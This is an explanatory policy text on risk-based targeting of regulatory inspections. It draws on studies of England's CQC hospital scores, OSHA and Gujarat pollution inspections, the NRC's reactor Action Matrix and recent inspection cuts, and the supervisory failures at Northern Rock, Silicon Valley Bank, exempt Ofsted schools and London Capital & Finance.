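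In *Risk-Based Targeting of Environmental Inspections* (2013), Braza and Krafve of the US Government Accountability Office describe splitting a regulator's inspections between a random statistical sample, which mainly collects data, and a risk-based sample. The regulator uses the statistical sample to predict how many violations inspectors would find at every other site and how long each inspection would take, then ranks those sites by expected violations per hour. A site with one expected violation and a five-hour inspection would rank above a site with three expected violations and a 30-hour inspection. A larger statistical sample improves the predictions but leaves fewer inspections to target. The ranking also counts all violations equally, so a regulator that cares about harm would need to weight them.

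Random checks are easy to cut because they find the fewest problems per visit. A regulator that wants to keep them should set their share of inspections in advance.

### A test on English hospitals

The best test of a regulator's risk scores comes from CQC, the English health and care regulator. It promised to inspect every NHS hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) whatever its score, so researchers could see how trusts with low risk scores had performed.

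CQC's scoring tool, Intelligent Monitoring, used about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and reports from whistleblowers. A trust scored 0 on an indicator for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk and 2 for elevated risk. CQC added up the points and divided the total by the maximum possible. If a trust had 150 indicators, with eight showing risk and four elevated risk, its score was 16 ÷ 300, or 5.3 per cent. That put it in band 3 of six, with band 1 the riskiest.

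In *Intelligent Monitoring?* (2016), Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues compared these scores with the results of 103 inspections at 90 trusts, just over half of all trusts in England. They matched each inspection to the trust's most recent score before it, which was on average 77 days old. Large teams of specialists carried out the inspections and rated two trusts Outstanding, 19 Good, 69 Requires improvement and 13 Inadequate (counting a trust twice if CQC inspected it twice).

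The researchers first tested whether a higher risk score went with lower odds of a good rating. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no relationship. For each extra percentage point of risk, the odds of a rating above a given line changed as follows:

| Dividing line between ratings | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding and Good | 0.38 | 0.14 to 1.05 |
| Good and Requires improvement | 0.94 | 0.80 to 1.10 |
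| Requires improvement and Inadequate | 0.90 | 0.76 to 1.07 |

All three ratios are below 1, as CQC would have hoped, but every interval includes 1. The impressive-looking figure of 0.38 depends on just two Outstanding trusts.

Griffiths and colleagues then tried the easier task of sorting trusts into two groups, using CQC's bands.

| Bands counted as high-risk | Ratings counted as poor | Poor trusts caught | Poor trusts missed | False alarms | Correct overall |
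|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Requires improvement or Inadequate | 39 | 43 | 11 | 47.6% |
| 1 only | Inadequate | 6 | 7 | 21 | 72.8% |

In the broader test, 78 per cent of the high-risk trusts were poor, but so were 81 per cent of the low-risk ones. The 72.8 per cent accuracy in the narrower test is also unimpressive, because predicting that no trust was Inadequate would have been right 87 per cent of the time.

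Six of the 27 trusts in Band 1 were Inadequate, compared with the three or four we would expect in 27 trusts chosen at random. A regulator that could inspect only 27 trusts might reasonably have started there, though it would have missed seven of the 13 Inadequate trusts. The difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.08), and with so few Inadequate trusts, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It shows that CQC had no good evidence that its scores worked, but not that the scores were worthless.

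CQC had claimed otherwise in March 2014, when its chief inspector, Mike Richards, said that trusts in band 1 had tended to give poorer care in the first 18 inspections, and called the tool "a good indicator of where problems are likely to be", according to Digital Health's *CQC updates trust risk ratings* (2014). He added that the pattern was not universal and that indicators were not judgements of quality. Eighteen inspections is a very small sample, and the early inspections mostly covered high-risk trusts. Of the 16 inspected trusts that Griffiths and colleagues matched to the first set of scores, 11 were in bands 1 to 3, which left only five low-risk trusts for comparison.

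The tool might have failed because it gave every indicator the same weight. Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, tested this by using a statistical model to set the weights. They had enough data on 57 indicators at 120 acute hospital trusts, and the model fitted to all 120 gave the right rating for 72 per cent of them. But a model with 57 adjustable weights can fit 120 trusts partly by matching their chance features. Some of the weights also made no sense, because they implied that more risk led to a better rating.

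Allen and colleagues therefore built a new model from the half of the trusts that CQC inspected first, then used it to predict the ratings of the other half. The model gave the correct rating for every trust in the first half and for 24 per cent in the second, one percentage point better than chance. Always predicting "Requires improvement" would have been right for 62 per cent of the 120 trusts. Machine-learning methods did no better. Good and Outstanding ratings were more common later in the cycle, which probably made prediction harder. A regulator that uses last year's results to score next year's firms faces the same difficulty.

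Converting figures into three grades also discarded a lot of information. Among the safety indicators, 94 per cent of scores showed no evidence of risk, although inspectors found much wider differences. A trust just below the limit on every indicator would have appeared to have no risk, while a trust slightly above the limit on one indicator and far below it on the rest would have looked worse. Allen and colleagues advise regulators to use the original figures and their trends, collect them for separate hospitals and departments, and test whether indicators predict the results of past inspections before adopting them.

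Both studies use CQC's ratings as the correct answer, but the ratings may be wrong. Inspectors can disagree, and a single rating for a trust with several hospitals may hide a dangerous ward. The indicators and inspectors may measure different things, such as death rates and the quality of leadership, so both could be accurate even when they disagree. CQC may have used other information to bring forward or delay some inspections, which could have biased the results in either direction. A stronger test would compare the scores and ratings with later harm to patients.

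Even an excellent score would have saved few inspections, since about four in five trusts were performing poorly. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that CQC might do better to keep inspecting every trust in turn, or to choose trusts at random, even if the gaps between inspections grew longer. Their argument is much weaker where dangerous firms are rare, because most inspections would go to safe firms.

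### Evidence that targeting can work

Two studies that used random inspections found that choosing the right firms can greatly increase the benefit of each visit. One concerns the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose inspection lottery was described earlier. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 per cent reduction. Arnold Ventures' summary of the lottery put the effect at 4 per cent over a slightly shorter period, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

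Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. At that upper limit, 1,000 inspections would prevent 4,800 serious injuries over five years instead of 2,400.

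Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well, which is reassuring for regulators whose scores predict only harm. But OSHA could not have known that the two rankings would give similar results without random inspections, which allow a fair comparison between inspected and uninspected workplaces.

These are simulations of what OSHA could have done, and nobody has yet shown the same gain in practice. Like the lottery's other results, they come from workplaces already known to be dangerous, so they provide little evidence about a low tier. Relying on employers' own injury figures is another weakness. Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that fully comply, and misses firms that under-report injuries or have serious hazards that have not yet hurt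 anyone.

The other study, described in J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested inspectors' judgement in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's pollution regulator and a team of researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections. Each was to get one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each of the next three. Inspectors could not choose which plants in the group received the extra visits. The other 479 continued as before.

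In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report that compliance rose only slightly when the number of inspections doubled. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose. When inspectors chose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

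If a random visit achieves a third as much as a chosen one, as that estimate suggests, a regulator that assigns a tenth of its inspections at random prevents roughly 7 per cent less pollution than it could have. Inspectors knew enough to find many of the worst plants, but Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. The loss from random checks may therefore be worth accepting.

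The Gujarat results don't contradict those from English hospitals. Gujarat's inspectors were looking for plants with extreme emissions, which they could measure. CQC was trying to summarise the work of many departments, often on several sites, in one number, and to use it to predict another that inspectors had reached by judgement. A regulator can't tell which case its own score resembles until it tests the score on firms it didn't select.

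### When to move a firm

Checks are useful only if the regulator acts on the results. An official may hesitate to move a firm up because that means admitting an earlier mistake, or because the team supervising the top tier is already short of staff. Written rules reduce this problem by specifying when the regulator reviews a firm's tier, what justifies a change and who decides.

Every firm needs a scheduled review, and the interval should depend on how fast firms can change. A lender with £4 billion in assets that grows by 60 per cent a year will pass £10 billion within two years. If the regulator reviews tiers every three years, the lender could spend a year above a £10 billion limit before anyone considers moving it. Silicon Valley Bank is the best-known case of a fast-growing firm that moved to closer supervision late.

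Certain events should therefore prompt a review before the next scheduled one:

| Event | Why the tier may be out of date | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | The firm's failure would do more harm, and its controls may not have kept up | Whether staff and systems have grown with the business |
| New line of business | Past results say little about the new risks | Who approved it, and what they knew about it |
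| Change of senior managers | Good controls may have depended on the people who left | Whether key checks still take place |
| Several complaints, or one from an insider | Harm may have begun that doesn't appear in the firm's reports | Whether the complaints have a common cause |

After an event such as a change of senior managers, the supervisor should make a quick check before moving a firm to a new tier. If 5 per cent of the 865 low-tier firms in the earlier example changed their senior managers in a year, a half-day call to each of those 43 firms would take about 22 days in total. Moving all of them into the high tier, at 60 days each, would take 2,580 days.

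When the check finds a serious problem, the regulator should quickly move the firm to a higher tier, even if the evidence is well short of proof, because putting a firm in too low a tier can do far more harm than putting it in too high a one.

Moving a firm down requires more evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an even chance that a firm in the top tier has fixed its problems. Firms that have fixed their problems pass an inspection 90 per cent of the time, and firms that have not fixed them pass 40 per cent of the time. If the inspections are independent, the chance that the firm has fixed its problems is 69 per cent after one pass, 84 per cent after two and 92 per cent after three.

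But slow exits require more staff. If ten firms enter the top tier each year, the regulator needs staff for ten firms if each stays one year, and for 30 if each stays three. Firms may also stop trying if they see little hope of release, as some students did in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment. A firm should therefore know exactly what it has to do to leave, and the regulator should inspect promptly once the firm reports that it has met those requirements.

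The regulator can often predict when a firm will move between tiers. A bank with £8 billion in assets that grows by 20 per cent a year will cross a £10 billion limit in about 15 months. If recruiting and training a team takes a year, the regulator has to start within three months.

Firms also need a way to appeal, ideally to an official who didn't choose the tier. A firm should stay in the higher tier during its appeal, or it will have a reason to appeal just to gain time. Appeals won't correct placements that are too low, because firms don't complain about those. If appeals are the regulator's only source of corrections, firms will drift into lower tiers over time. Random checks and a right for staff to propose a higher tier help counter this drift.

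### The reactor oversight matrix

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines such rules in its Reactor Oversight Process, which it introduced in 2000 to replace a system that many considered inconsistent and subjective. Every plant gets a baseline inspection programme, however well it performs, and at least two inspectors work permanently at each site. Until recently, the baseline programme took about 2,012 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors, which is more than a year's work for one inspector. A regulator with thousands of firms could not maintain such a high minimum level of contact with each one.

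Inspectors' findings provide half of the evidence. The rest comes from performance indicators, which operators report every quarter. The NRC grades both by colour: Green for very low safety significance, then White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. It then looks up its response in a table, the Action Matrix. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a manual issued on 14 May, sets out the current version:

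| Column | What puts a reactor there | NRC's main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Baseline inspection |
| 2 | Any other White results | An extra inspection of how the operator dealt with the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow result | A broader inspection, including the NRC's own check of how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | The broadest inspection, a review of safety culture and written commitments to improve |
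| 5 | Unacceptable performance | An order to shut down |

More senior officials get involved as a reactor moves to a higher column, and an operator in column 4 normally has to meet the commissioners within six months. The NRC adopted the matrix to make its actions objective, predictable and transparent. Officials can depart from it, but the agency's most senior staff member has to approve each exception and tell the commissioners.

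NRC staff review each reactor continuously, every quarter and at the end of the year, but they can move a reactor to a different column without waiting for a scheduled review. Once the NRC confirms a significant finding, it can write to tell the operator the new column, normally within two weeks.

The rules also ensure that the time the NRC takes to reach a decision does not keep a reactor out of a higher column. Suppose a reactor is in column 3 for a Yellow finding, which the NRC closes in February. In March, inspectors identify another problem, and in June the NRC confirms it as Yellow. The new finding counts from 1 January, the first day of the quarter in which inspectors identified it. The two Yellow findings therefore count as open at the same time, and the reactor moves to column 4.

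If an indicator is about to cross a limit, the NRC can plan and schedule the extra inspection before the quarter ends, so officials lose little time. The reactor stays in its column until the final figures arrive, which means the operator is not formally downgraded because of a forecast.

A reactor can leave a higher column only when there is evidence of improvement. Until 2023, a finding counted for at least four quarters. It now counts until the operator passes the extra inspection, however long that takes. If an indicator returns to Green before then, the NRC replaces it with a finding of the indicator's previous colour, so one good quarter isn't enough. A reactor in column 4 stays there until the operator has met its written commitments, and the NRC can add up to 200 hours of inspection for up to two years afterwards. An operator can appeal against a finding's grade, but the finding counts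 until the NRC changes the grade in writing.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a campaign group, describes how the matrix worked at a plant run by the Arizona Public Service Company. When the plant's results began to worsen, the company blamed isolated events and statistical flukes. The reactors moved to column 2, and the extra inspections found several more events of the kind the company had called isolated. As the reactors moved through columns 3 and 4, the company replaced the plant's senior managers. A tier system should work this way, with a modest warning leading to closer inspection. But closer inspection will find more faults at almost any plant, so a fair comparison with other reactors has to allow for the extra inspection hours.

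The NRC has made the matrix more lenient toward repeated small problems. Under the manual in NRC (2007), two White results in the same safety area were enough to classify that area as degraded, as was one Yellow. The NRC changed the definition in 2015 and revised the rules for entering columns 2, 3 and 4 in May 2026. Now only a Yellow or Red result takes a reactor beyond column 2, although an operator with several White results in one area must look for a common cause.

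White findings that the operator itself identifies no longer move a reactor out of column 1. This rewards operators for looking for their own faults, which inspectors might never find. It also means a reactor can have several such faults without extra inspection, beyond a sample check of how the operator investigated them.

### Cuts to baseline inspection in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has also reduced the inspections that every plant receives. In July 2025, it told inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks in each procedure instead of the usual number. On 25 March 2026, the commissioners approved much larger changes. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, these measures, together with proposed changes to security inspections, would cut baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent, from 2,012 to about 1,250 a year at the typical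 site. The resident inspectors will remain, but the NRC will do some inspections remotely.

The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) changes the 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years. It keeps a team inspection every three years of how operators find and fix problems, but Obadina and Siwy's *Inspection Procedure Changes* shows that the team will shrink from four people to two and cover one area instead of four. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that in April the commissioners also decided to stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028. Operators will run the exercises while the NRC observes.

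The NRC justifies the cuts on the grounds that reactors have become safer. Accident precursors (faults or events above a set level of risk) fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years. Sudden shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half their rate in the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. White, Yellow and Red findings have averaged about 70 per cent fewer since 2015 than before. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top category for 2025 and the other five in the second.

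The figures for precursors and shutdowns are the stronger evidence, because they depend much less on how hard inspectors look. They make it likely that reactors have become safer. But they don't show how safe reactors would have been with fewer inspections, since required inspection hours fell by only 7 per cent over the same 25 years. The NRC says it can't calculate how many hours effective oversight needs.

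The NRC also dropped or merged some procedures because they had found few problems. Inspectors had used these procedures at every plant, so the results are better evidence than a clean record in a tier that nobody visits. Yet an inspection can find little because operators prepare for it. For example, the NRC ended its separate check of the indicators that operators report because the check had uncovered few errors that would have changed a reactor's column. Parts of it will continue within other inspections. If operators come to expect less scrutiny of their figures, the old error rate may no longer be a good guide.

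A new rule on minor faults may have the widest effect on what the NRC knows. Inspectors have used updated guidance to decide which faults to record since 18 May 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC expects to document fewer findings of very low significance, although operators must still correct the faults. At least one member of staff formally disagreed with the change. Findings of very low significance don't move a reactor to another column, but the NRC uses them as an early warning. If a site has 20 findings in a year linked to human performance, or 12 linked to how it finds and fixes problems, the NRC raises the matter with the operator. With fewer findings recorded, a site whose performance hasn't changed is less likely to reach those totals.

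The commissioners have ordered a review of the combined effects within two years of issuing related new rules, and staff can restore inspections if safety declines significantly. Even with fewer inspectors, a decline would show up as more shutdowns or precursors, but only after something has gone wrong. To detect a decline sooner, the NRC could inspect a few randomly chosen reactors under the old baseline programme and compare the findings with those from other reactors.

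## What happened when high-risk firms were supervised as low-risk

Regulators often learn that they placed a firm in too low a risk tier only after something goes wrong. Investigators have examined the records in detail for two banks, Northern Rock in Britain and Silicon Valley Bank in the United States, and for London Capital & Finance, a British company that sold bonds to small investors. England's schools inspectorate, Ofsted, also published what it found when it went back to schools it had stopped inspecting routinely. The regulators made different mistakes, and better tiers would have corrected only some of them.

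### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that expanded rapidly in the years before 2007. Its larger rivals funded their mortgages largely from deposits, but Northern Rock relied heavily on borrowing from other financial institutions. It had to keep renewing those loans, so it would quickly run short of money if lenders became nervous.

The FSA correctly classed Northern Rock as a high-impact firm but thought it needed little attention. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) describes how an FSA panel put the bank under the lightest regime about 18 months before it collapsed, and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three. The panel met in February 2006, according to a column reposted by EMAG, a campaign group for Equitable Life policyholders. Its members saw the conclusions of other officials' meetings with the bank, but not the meeting records. *The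 blame game* (Moore, 2008) adds that supervisors did not have to give such panels any developed financial analysis. The panel therefore had little chance of noticing how differently Northern Rock funded itself.

Between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, supervisors held eight of their regular meetings with Northern Rock: none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Of those seven, five took place on a single day and two were by telephone. Moore compares this with an average of 43 at the five largest retail banks. Northern Rock was also the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme, which sets out the problems a firm has to fix.

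The bank's supervisors knew more about insurance than banking. Until June 2006, a department that mainly dealt with insurers supervised the bank. The bank then moved to a team whose only other major firm was an insurance group. It was not grouped with other deposit-takers until February 2007, six months before its funding dried up.

In September 2007 the Bank of England had to lend to Northern Rock to keep it open, and savers queued outside branches to withdraw their money. The Treasury then guaranteed its deposits and many of its other debts. These guarantees covered up to £51 billion, according to the National Audit Office (2009), which is very different from the amount taxpayers eventually lost. The government took the bank into public ownership in February 2008.

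The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, asked its internal auditors to investigate. Their findings appear in an FSA press release reproduced by Mondo Visione, a financial news site:

- Supervisors did not press the bank's managers about the weakness of its business model as markets changed.
- Line managers did not properly check the quality and intensity of the supervisors' work.
- Too few staff supervised the bank directly.
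- The FSA did not make sure that supervisors used all the information it had about risk.

The auditors placed Northern Rock at the extreme end of the high-impact firms they examined and said its treatment did not reflect the FSA's normal practice. They supported the risk-based system but blamed how officials had applied it. Central Banking's *Lessons of Northern Rock* reports that a committee of MPs had already concluded that the FSA devoted too little time and too few resources to the bank.

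The lack of contact between reviews probably did more damage than the three-year gap itself, though the gap attracted much of the criticism. Sants called it far too long, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA to consider Rock lessons*. But if the FSA had kept the two-year gap, the next full review would have been due in February 2008, five months after the rescue.

It is also unclear whether better supervision would have saved the bank. The FSA's board thought the bank might well have failed anyway, and Sants said this was impossible to judge. Supervisors would have had to persuade a growing bank to change how it funded itself while that funding was still cheap and plentiful. Varma, in *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision*, objects more generally that anyone can criticise supervisors with hindsight. That objection applies less to criticism based on the meeting counts, because the FSA could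 have compared Northern Rock with other large banks at the time.

After the audit, the FSA set a minimum number of supervisory staff for every high-impact firm and created a group of specialists to check how those firms were supervised. Previously, a large bank could receive very little attention if supervisors thought it unlikely to fail.

The formula for setting a cut-off partly supports this rule. Suppose close supervision of a very large bank costs an extra £2 million a year and prevents a quarter of failures, and a failure would do £10 billion of harm. The cut-off is then a failure probability of 2 ÷ (0.25 × 10,000), or 0.08 per cent a year. Close supervision is worthwhile even if the bank would fail only once in 1,250 years, and no scoring system can reliably distinguish that rate from once in 5,000 years.

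However, the minimum also directs staff to large firms that are safe, and those staff must be hired or taken from other work. If a failure would cost £100 million instead of £10 billion, the cut-off at the same cost is 8 per cent, so a regulator that ignores probability would waste a lot of effort. The rule also makes size more important, although an analyst quoted by Moore drew almost the opposite lesson from Northern Rock. He thought the FSA had always concentrated on the very largest firms, and that the case showed how much harm smaller ones could do. A minimum number of staff would not by itself have given Northern Rock's supervisors experience of banking.

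### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly technology companies and the funds that invested in them. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent a year loses about a fifth of its market value if market rates rise to 4 per cent. A bank that holds the bond until it matures gets its money back, but it takes the loss if it has to sell early to repay depositors.

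The Federal Reserve reviewed its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank in a 2023 report led by Michael Barr, then its Vice Chair for Supervision. Every year from 2017 to 2021, supervisors had rated the bank and its parent company satisfactory overall, and the bank's management satisfactory as well. They gave the bank the highest possible rating for liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals.

During those years Silicon Valley Bank was in the portfolio for regional banks. In July 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank portfolio from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, to match a new law. The review estimates that this delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. Supervisors spent fewer hours on the bank between 2017 and 2019 even as it grew rapidly, and even fewer in 2020, when they canceled examinations because of the pandemic. Many of the examiners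 came from a pool that dealt with small and regional banks, so they may have lacked experience with larger ones.

Supervisors could have watched the bank more closely as it approached $100 billion in assets, but staff told the review that senior officials worried about imposing large-bank requirements before a bank reached that threshold. The Federal Reserve also had no defined plan for moving the bank into large-bank supervision, so it built a new team after the bank crossed the threshold. Staff described the sudden change as a "cliff effect".

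| Date | What happened | Months since the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | The bank moves to the large-bank portfolio | 0 |
| May and July 2021 | The old team issues satisfactory ratings for the bank and its parent | 3 to 5 |
| November 2021 | The new team reports six weaknesses in liquidity management | 9 |
| May 2022 | Supervisors find serious faults in the board, risk management and internal audit | 15 |
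| August 2022 | Supervisors lower the management rating | 18 |
| November 2022 | Supervisors report faults in how the bank models interest-rate risk | 21 |
| 10 March 2023 | Regulators close the bank | 25 |

The new supervisors had considered rating the bank's governance poor in autumn 2021, but they and their colleagues decided they lacked enough evidence to overturn a satisfactory rating issued only months earlier. They waited for another examination, which delayed the downgrade by most of a year. The poor rating in August 2022 should normally have led to an agreement with the bank on what it would fix, but officials were still drafting that agreement when the bank failed.

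By December 2022 the team had told senior officials that customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, or 12.5 per cent of their total balances, and that the bank could face large losses if it had to sell bonds to meet further withdrawals. That is roughly what happened in March 2023. The government protected all depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion.

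Barr's review blames the bank's managers, its supervisors, lighter rules and a change of policy at the Federal Reserve after 2018. Staff said they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021, for instance, they told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding (an informal enforcement action) about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

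The evidence for this explanation varies in quality. The higher threshold is documented, and its effect on the date of the transfer is easy to work out. The pressure on staff is harder to establish, because no written policy required them to act differently and the evidence comes mainly from interviews after the failure, when staff had reason to blame their superiors. The review itself calls the effect of the policy changes difficult to judge.

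In a separate investigation, the Federal Reserve's inspector general put more emphasis on the bank's unusual business and on supervision that had not kept up with its growth. Banking groups have argued that examiners looked at the wrong things, a view close to Bowman's.

The 31 findings still open when the bank failed allow a rough test of the banking groups' argument. Sorted by subject, they are:

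| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Computer systems, data and outside suppliers | 15 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 |
| Money laundering, sanctions and trust services | 3 |

Nearly half of the supervisors' findings concerned computer systems, data or suppliers, which had little to do with the failure. Only one dealt directly with interest-rate risk, and supervisors sent it less than four months before the bank closed. They never lowered their satisfactory rating for the bank's exposure to market prices. The banking groups are therefore largely right about interest-rate risk. They are less convincing about liquidity, because supervisors reported six relevant weaknesses 16 months before the failure but did not make the bank fix them in time.

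The Federal Reserve's system for checking its supervisors did not help either. Each year, staff in Washington grade how well each regional Reserve Bank supervises its banks. From 2019 to 2022 they gave the San Francisco Reserve Bank, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, one of the top two grades for both its regional and its large-bank programmes. In 2022 they praised the new team's handling of the transfer.

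### English schools exempt from inspection

From 2012 to 2020, the government exempted schools that Ofsted had rated outstanding from routine inspection, to reduce the burden on them and give them more freedom. Ofsted still assessed each school's risk using exam results, staffing data, complaints and other information, and could inspect if it had concerns. In 2018/19, it inspected 11 per cent of the exempt schools.

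At the end of the exemption, 43 per cent of about 3,400 outstanding schools had gone at least ten years without a graded inspection, which is one that can change a school's overall grade. Many had changed their headteacher and governors in that time. Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) gives the results for the first 371 schools to receive one in 2021/22, on average more than 13 years after the last:

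| New grade | Share of schools | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 17% | 63 |
| Good | 62% | 230 |
| Requires improvement | 17% | 63 |
| Inadequate | 4% | 15 |

About 308 of the 371 schools therefore lost the top grade. Most of these dropped only to good, which is less worrying for pupils than the results at about 78 of the 371 schools (21 per cent), which needed improvement or were inadequate. Inspectors also found ineffective safeguarding, meaning poor protection of pupils from harm, at 3 per cent of the schools. Ofsted's figures don't measure how much pupils lost, but parents who chose these schools for their grade were relying on information that was often more than a decade old.

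The results also cast doubt on Ofsted's risk assessments. During the exemption, inspectors visited outstanding schools mainly because data or a complaint had raised concerns, and in 71 per cent of those inspections the school lost its grade. If the assessments worked well, the schools they had never flagged should have done much better. Instead, 83 per cent of the schools inspected in 2021/22 lost the grade, although most had passed many risk assessments without prompting a visit.

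The two percentages aren't strictly comparable. The earlier visits included shorter inspections and repeat visits to the same school, and some followed a change such as a school taking on another age group. Inspectors also went first to the schools they had not graded for longest, so the first results may well be worse than those for exempt schools as a whole. The standards had also changed, and Ofsted had not inspected 82 per cent of the exempt schools under either of its two most recent frameworks. About a fifth had received their last grade from a lighter type of inspection used between 2006 and 2009. Some schools may therefore never have met the current standard, or may have declined long ago under a different head.

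Schools that Ofsted had graded more recently seem to have done somewhat better. Ofsted gave 130 exempt schools an ungraded inspection, which it mostly uses for schools last graded after September 2015. Inspectors had no concerns about the grade at 41 per cent of these schools, whereas 17 per cent of those given a graded inspection kept their grade. An ungraded inspection is an easier test, but the difference is consistent with the oldest ratings being the least reliable.

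Of the previously exempt primary schools that Ofsted graded in 2021/22, 21 per cent needed improvement or were inadequate, about twice the share among all primary schools at their latest inspection. For secondary schools, the figures were 21 per cent of those previously exempt and 20 per cent of all schools, so the top-rated schools had become about as likely to have serious weaknesses as any other. Ofsted sees this as evidence for routine inspection. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the government accepted the main point when it ended the exemption.

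### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance sold "mini-bonds", a high-risk investment that promises regular interest, often to inexperienced investors. It told them it lent their money to a range of small businesses. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the FSA's successors, had authorised the company for credit-related activities. Issuing mini-bonds did not require authorisation, but advertisements for them had to follow the FCA's rules.

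The FCA's *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation* (2020) says the authority supervised some 60,000 firms. Only the largest had a named supervisor, according to an FCA glossary. For most of the others, the FCA watched markets for signs of trouble and responded to events. London Capital & Finance was among 50,000 firms that the FCA placed under a "limited strategy" when it took over consumer credit from another regulator, and the firm received no proactive supervision from 2014 to early 2019. This comes from *Takeaways from the Gloster report*, a summary by Bond Review, a blog that is very hostile to the FCA but cites the paragraphs it relies on.

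The FCA received repeated warnings about the company. In January 2017 an anonymous writer sent the Metropolitan Police a letter, copied to the FCA, alleging that the company had raised £30 million and "lent" it to businesses controlled by its main figures. Comsure (2020) reports that the FCA contacted the detective who had received the letter and later closed the matter. Also in January 2017, according to Bond Review, the company told the FCA that it paid 25 per cent of investors' money in commission.

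That figure alone should have prompted questions. If an investor put in £100 and £25 went on commission, only £75 was left to lend. To pay 8 per cent interest for three years and then return the £100, the company would have to earn about 20 per cent a year on the £75, before its own costs. An accountant who worked on the later investigation found that it needed to charge borrowers up to 29 per cent. A business with good security could normally have borrowed for much less.

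FCA staff dealt with the company many times without connecting what they knew. New City Agenda's *London Capital & Finance* reports that they intervened six times over its advertisements, which at one point said investors were "100% protected". They apparently did not tell the colleagues who were considering the company's application for wider permissions. Members of the public also called to report suspected fraud, but call-handlers often did not pass these reports on because the bonds were outside the FCA's normal remit. Some assured callers that the company was safe because the FCA had authorised it.

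The FCA briefly examined the company more closely when it applied in October 2016 to hold clients' money. Officials put the application in the second most demanding of four risk channels and asked detailed questions. The company withdrew that request in June 2017. This did not make the company safer, but according to Bond Review, officials then moved the rest of the application to a less demanding channel and accepted the company's answers at face value.

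The FCA finally acted because an employee searching an outside database for something else found a report about the company. Officials made an unannounced visit in December 2018, and the company entered administration, a form of insolvency, on 30 January 2019. By then 11,625 investors held bonds worth £237 million, an average of about £20,400 each. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* (2021), the administrators initially estimated that investors might recover as little as 20 per cent of their money, which would mean a loss of about £190 million. If the £30 million figure in the anonymous letter was accurate, investors bought most of the bonds after the FCA received that letter.

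The Treasury directed the FCA to commission an independent investigation by Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired Court of Appeal judge. Her 2020 report concluded that the FCA had not supervised the company well enough to meet the FCA's legal objectives. She blamed gaps in the regulator's policies, such as the lack of clear instructions on when to report an allegation of fraud. She also found that no policy required supervisors to examine a firm's finances after such an allegation. Gloster thought it at least possible that earlier intervention would have kept the company from raising so much money.

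The FCA apologised and accepted all nine recommendations addressed to it, but it also argued that the draft report relied on hindsight and did not allow for its need to set priorities. This argument has some merit, because the FCA receives more than 200,000 calls a year and can't investigate every firm that someone distrusts. Andrew Bailey, its chief executive from 2016 to 2020, told the committee that the warnings were buried among those calls and that he had inherited no system for extracting them.

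The defence is weaker for the warnings that reached people who could have acted on them. The officials who corrected the advertisements already knew which company they were dealing with. They didn't need much expertise to be suspicious, either. Gloster pointed out that members of the public had noticed several problems in the company's figures, although the FCA claimed that only a forensic accountant would have noticed them. The FCA can't blame everything on fraudsters who deceived it, although the company's auditors also reported nothing wrong.

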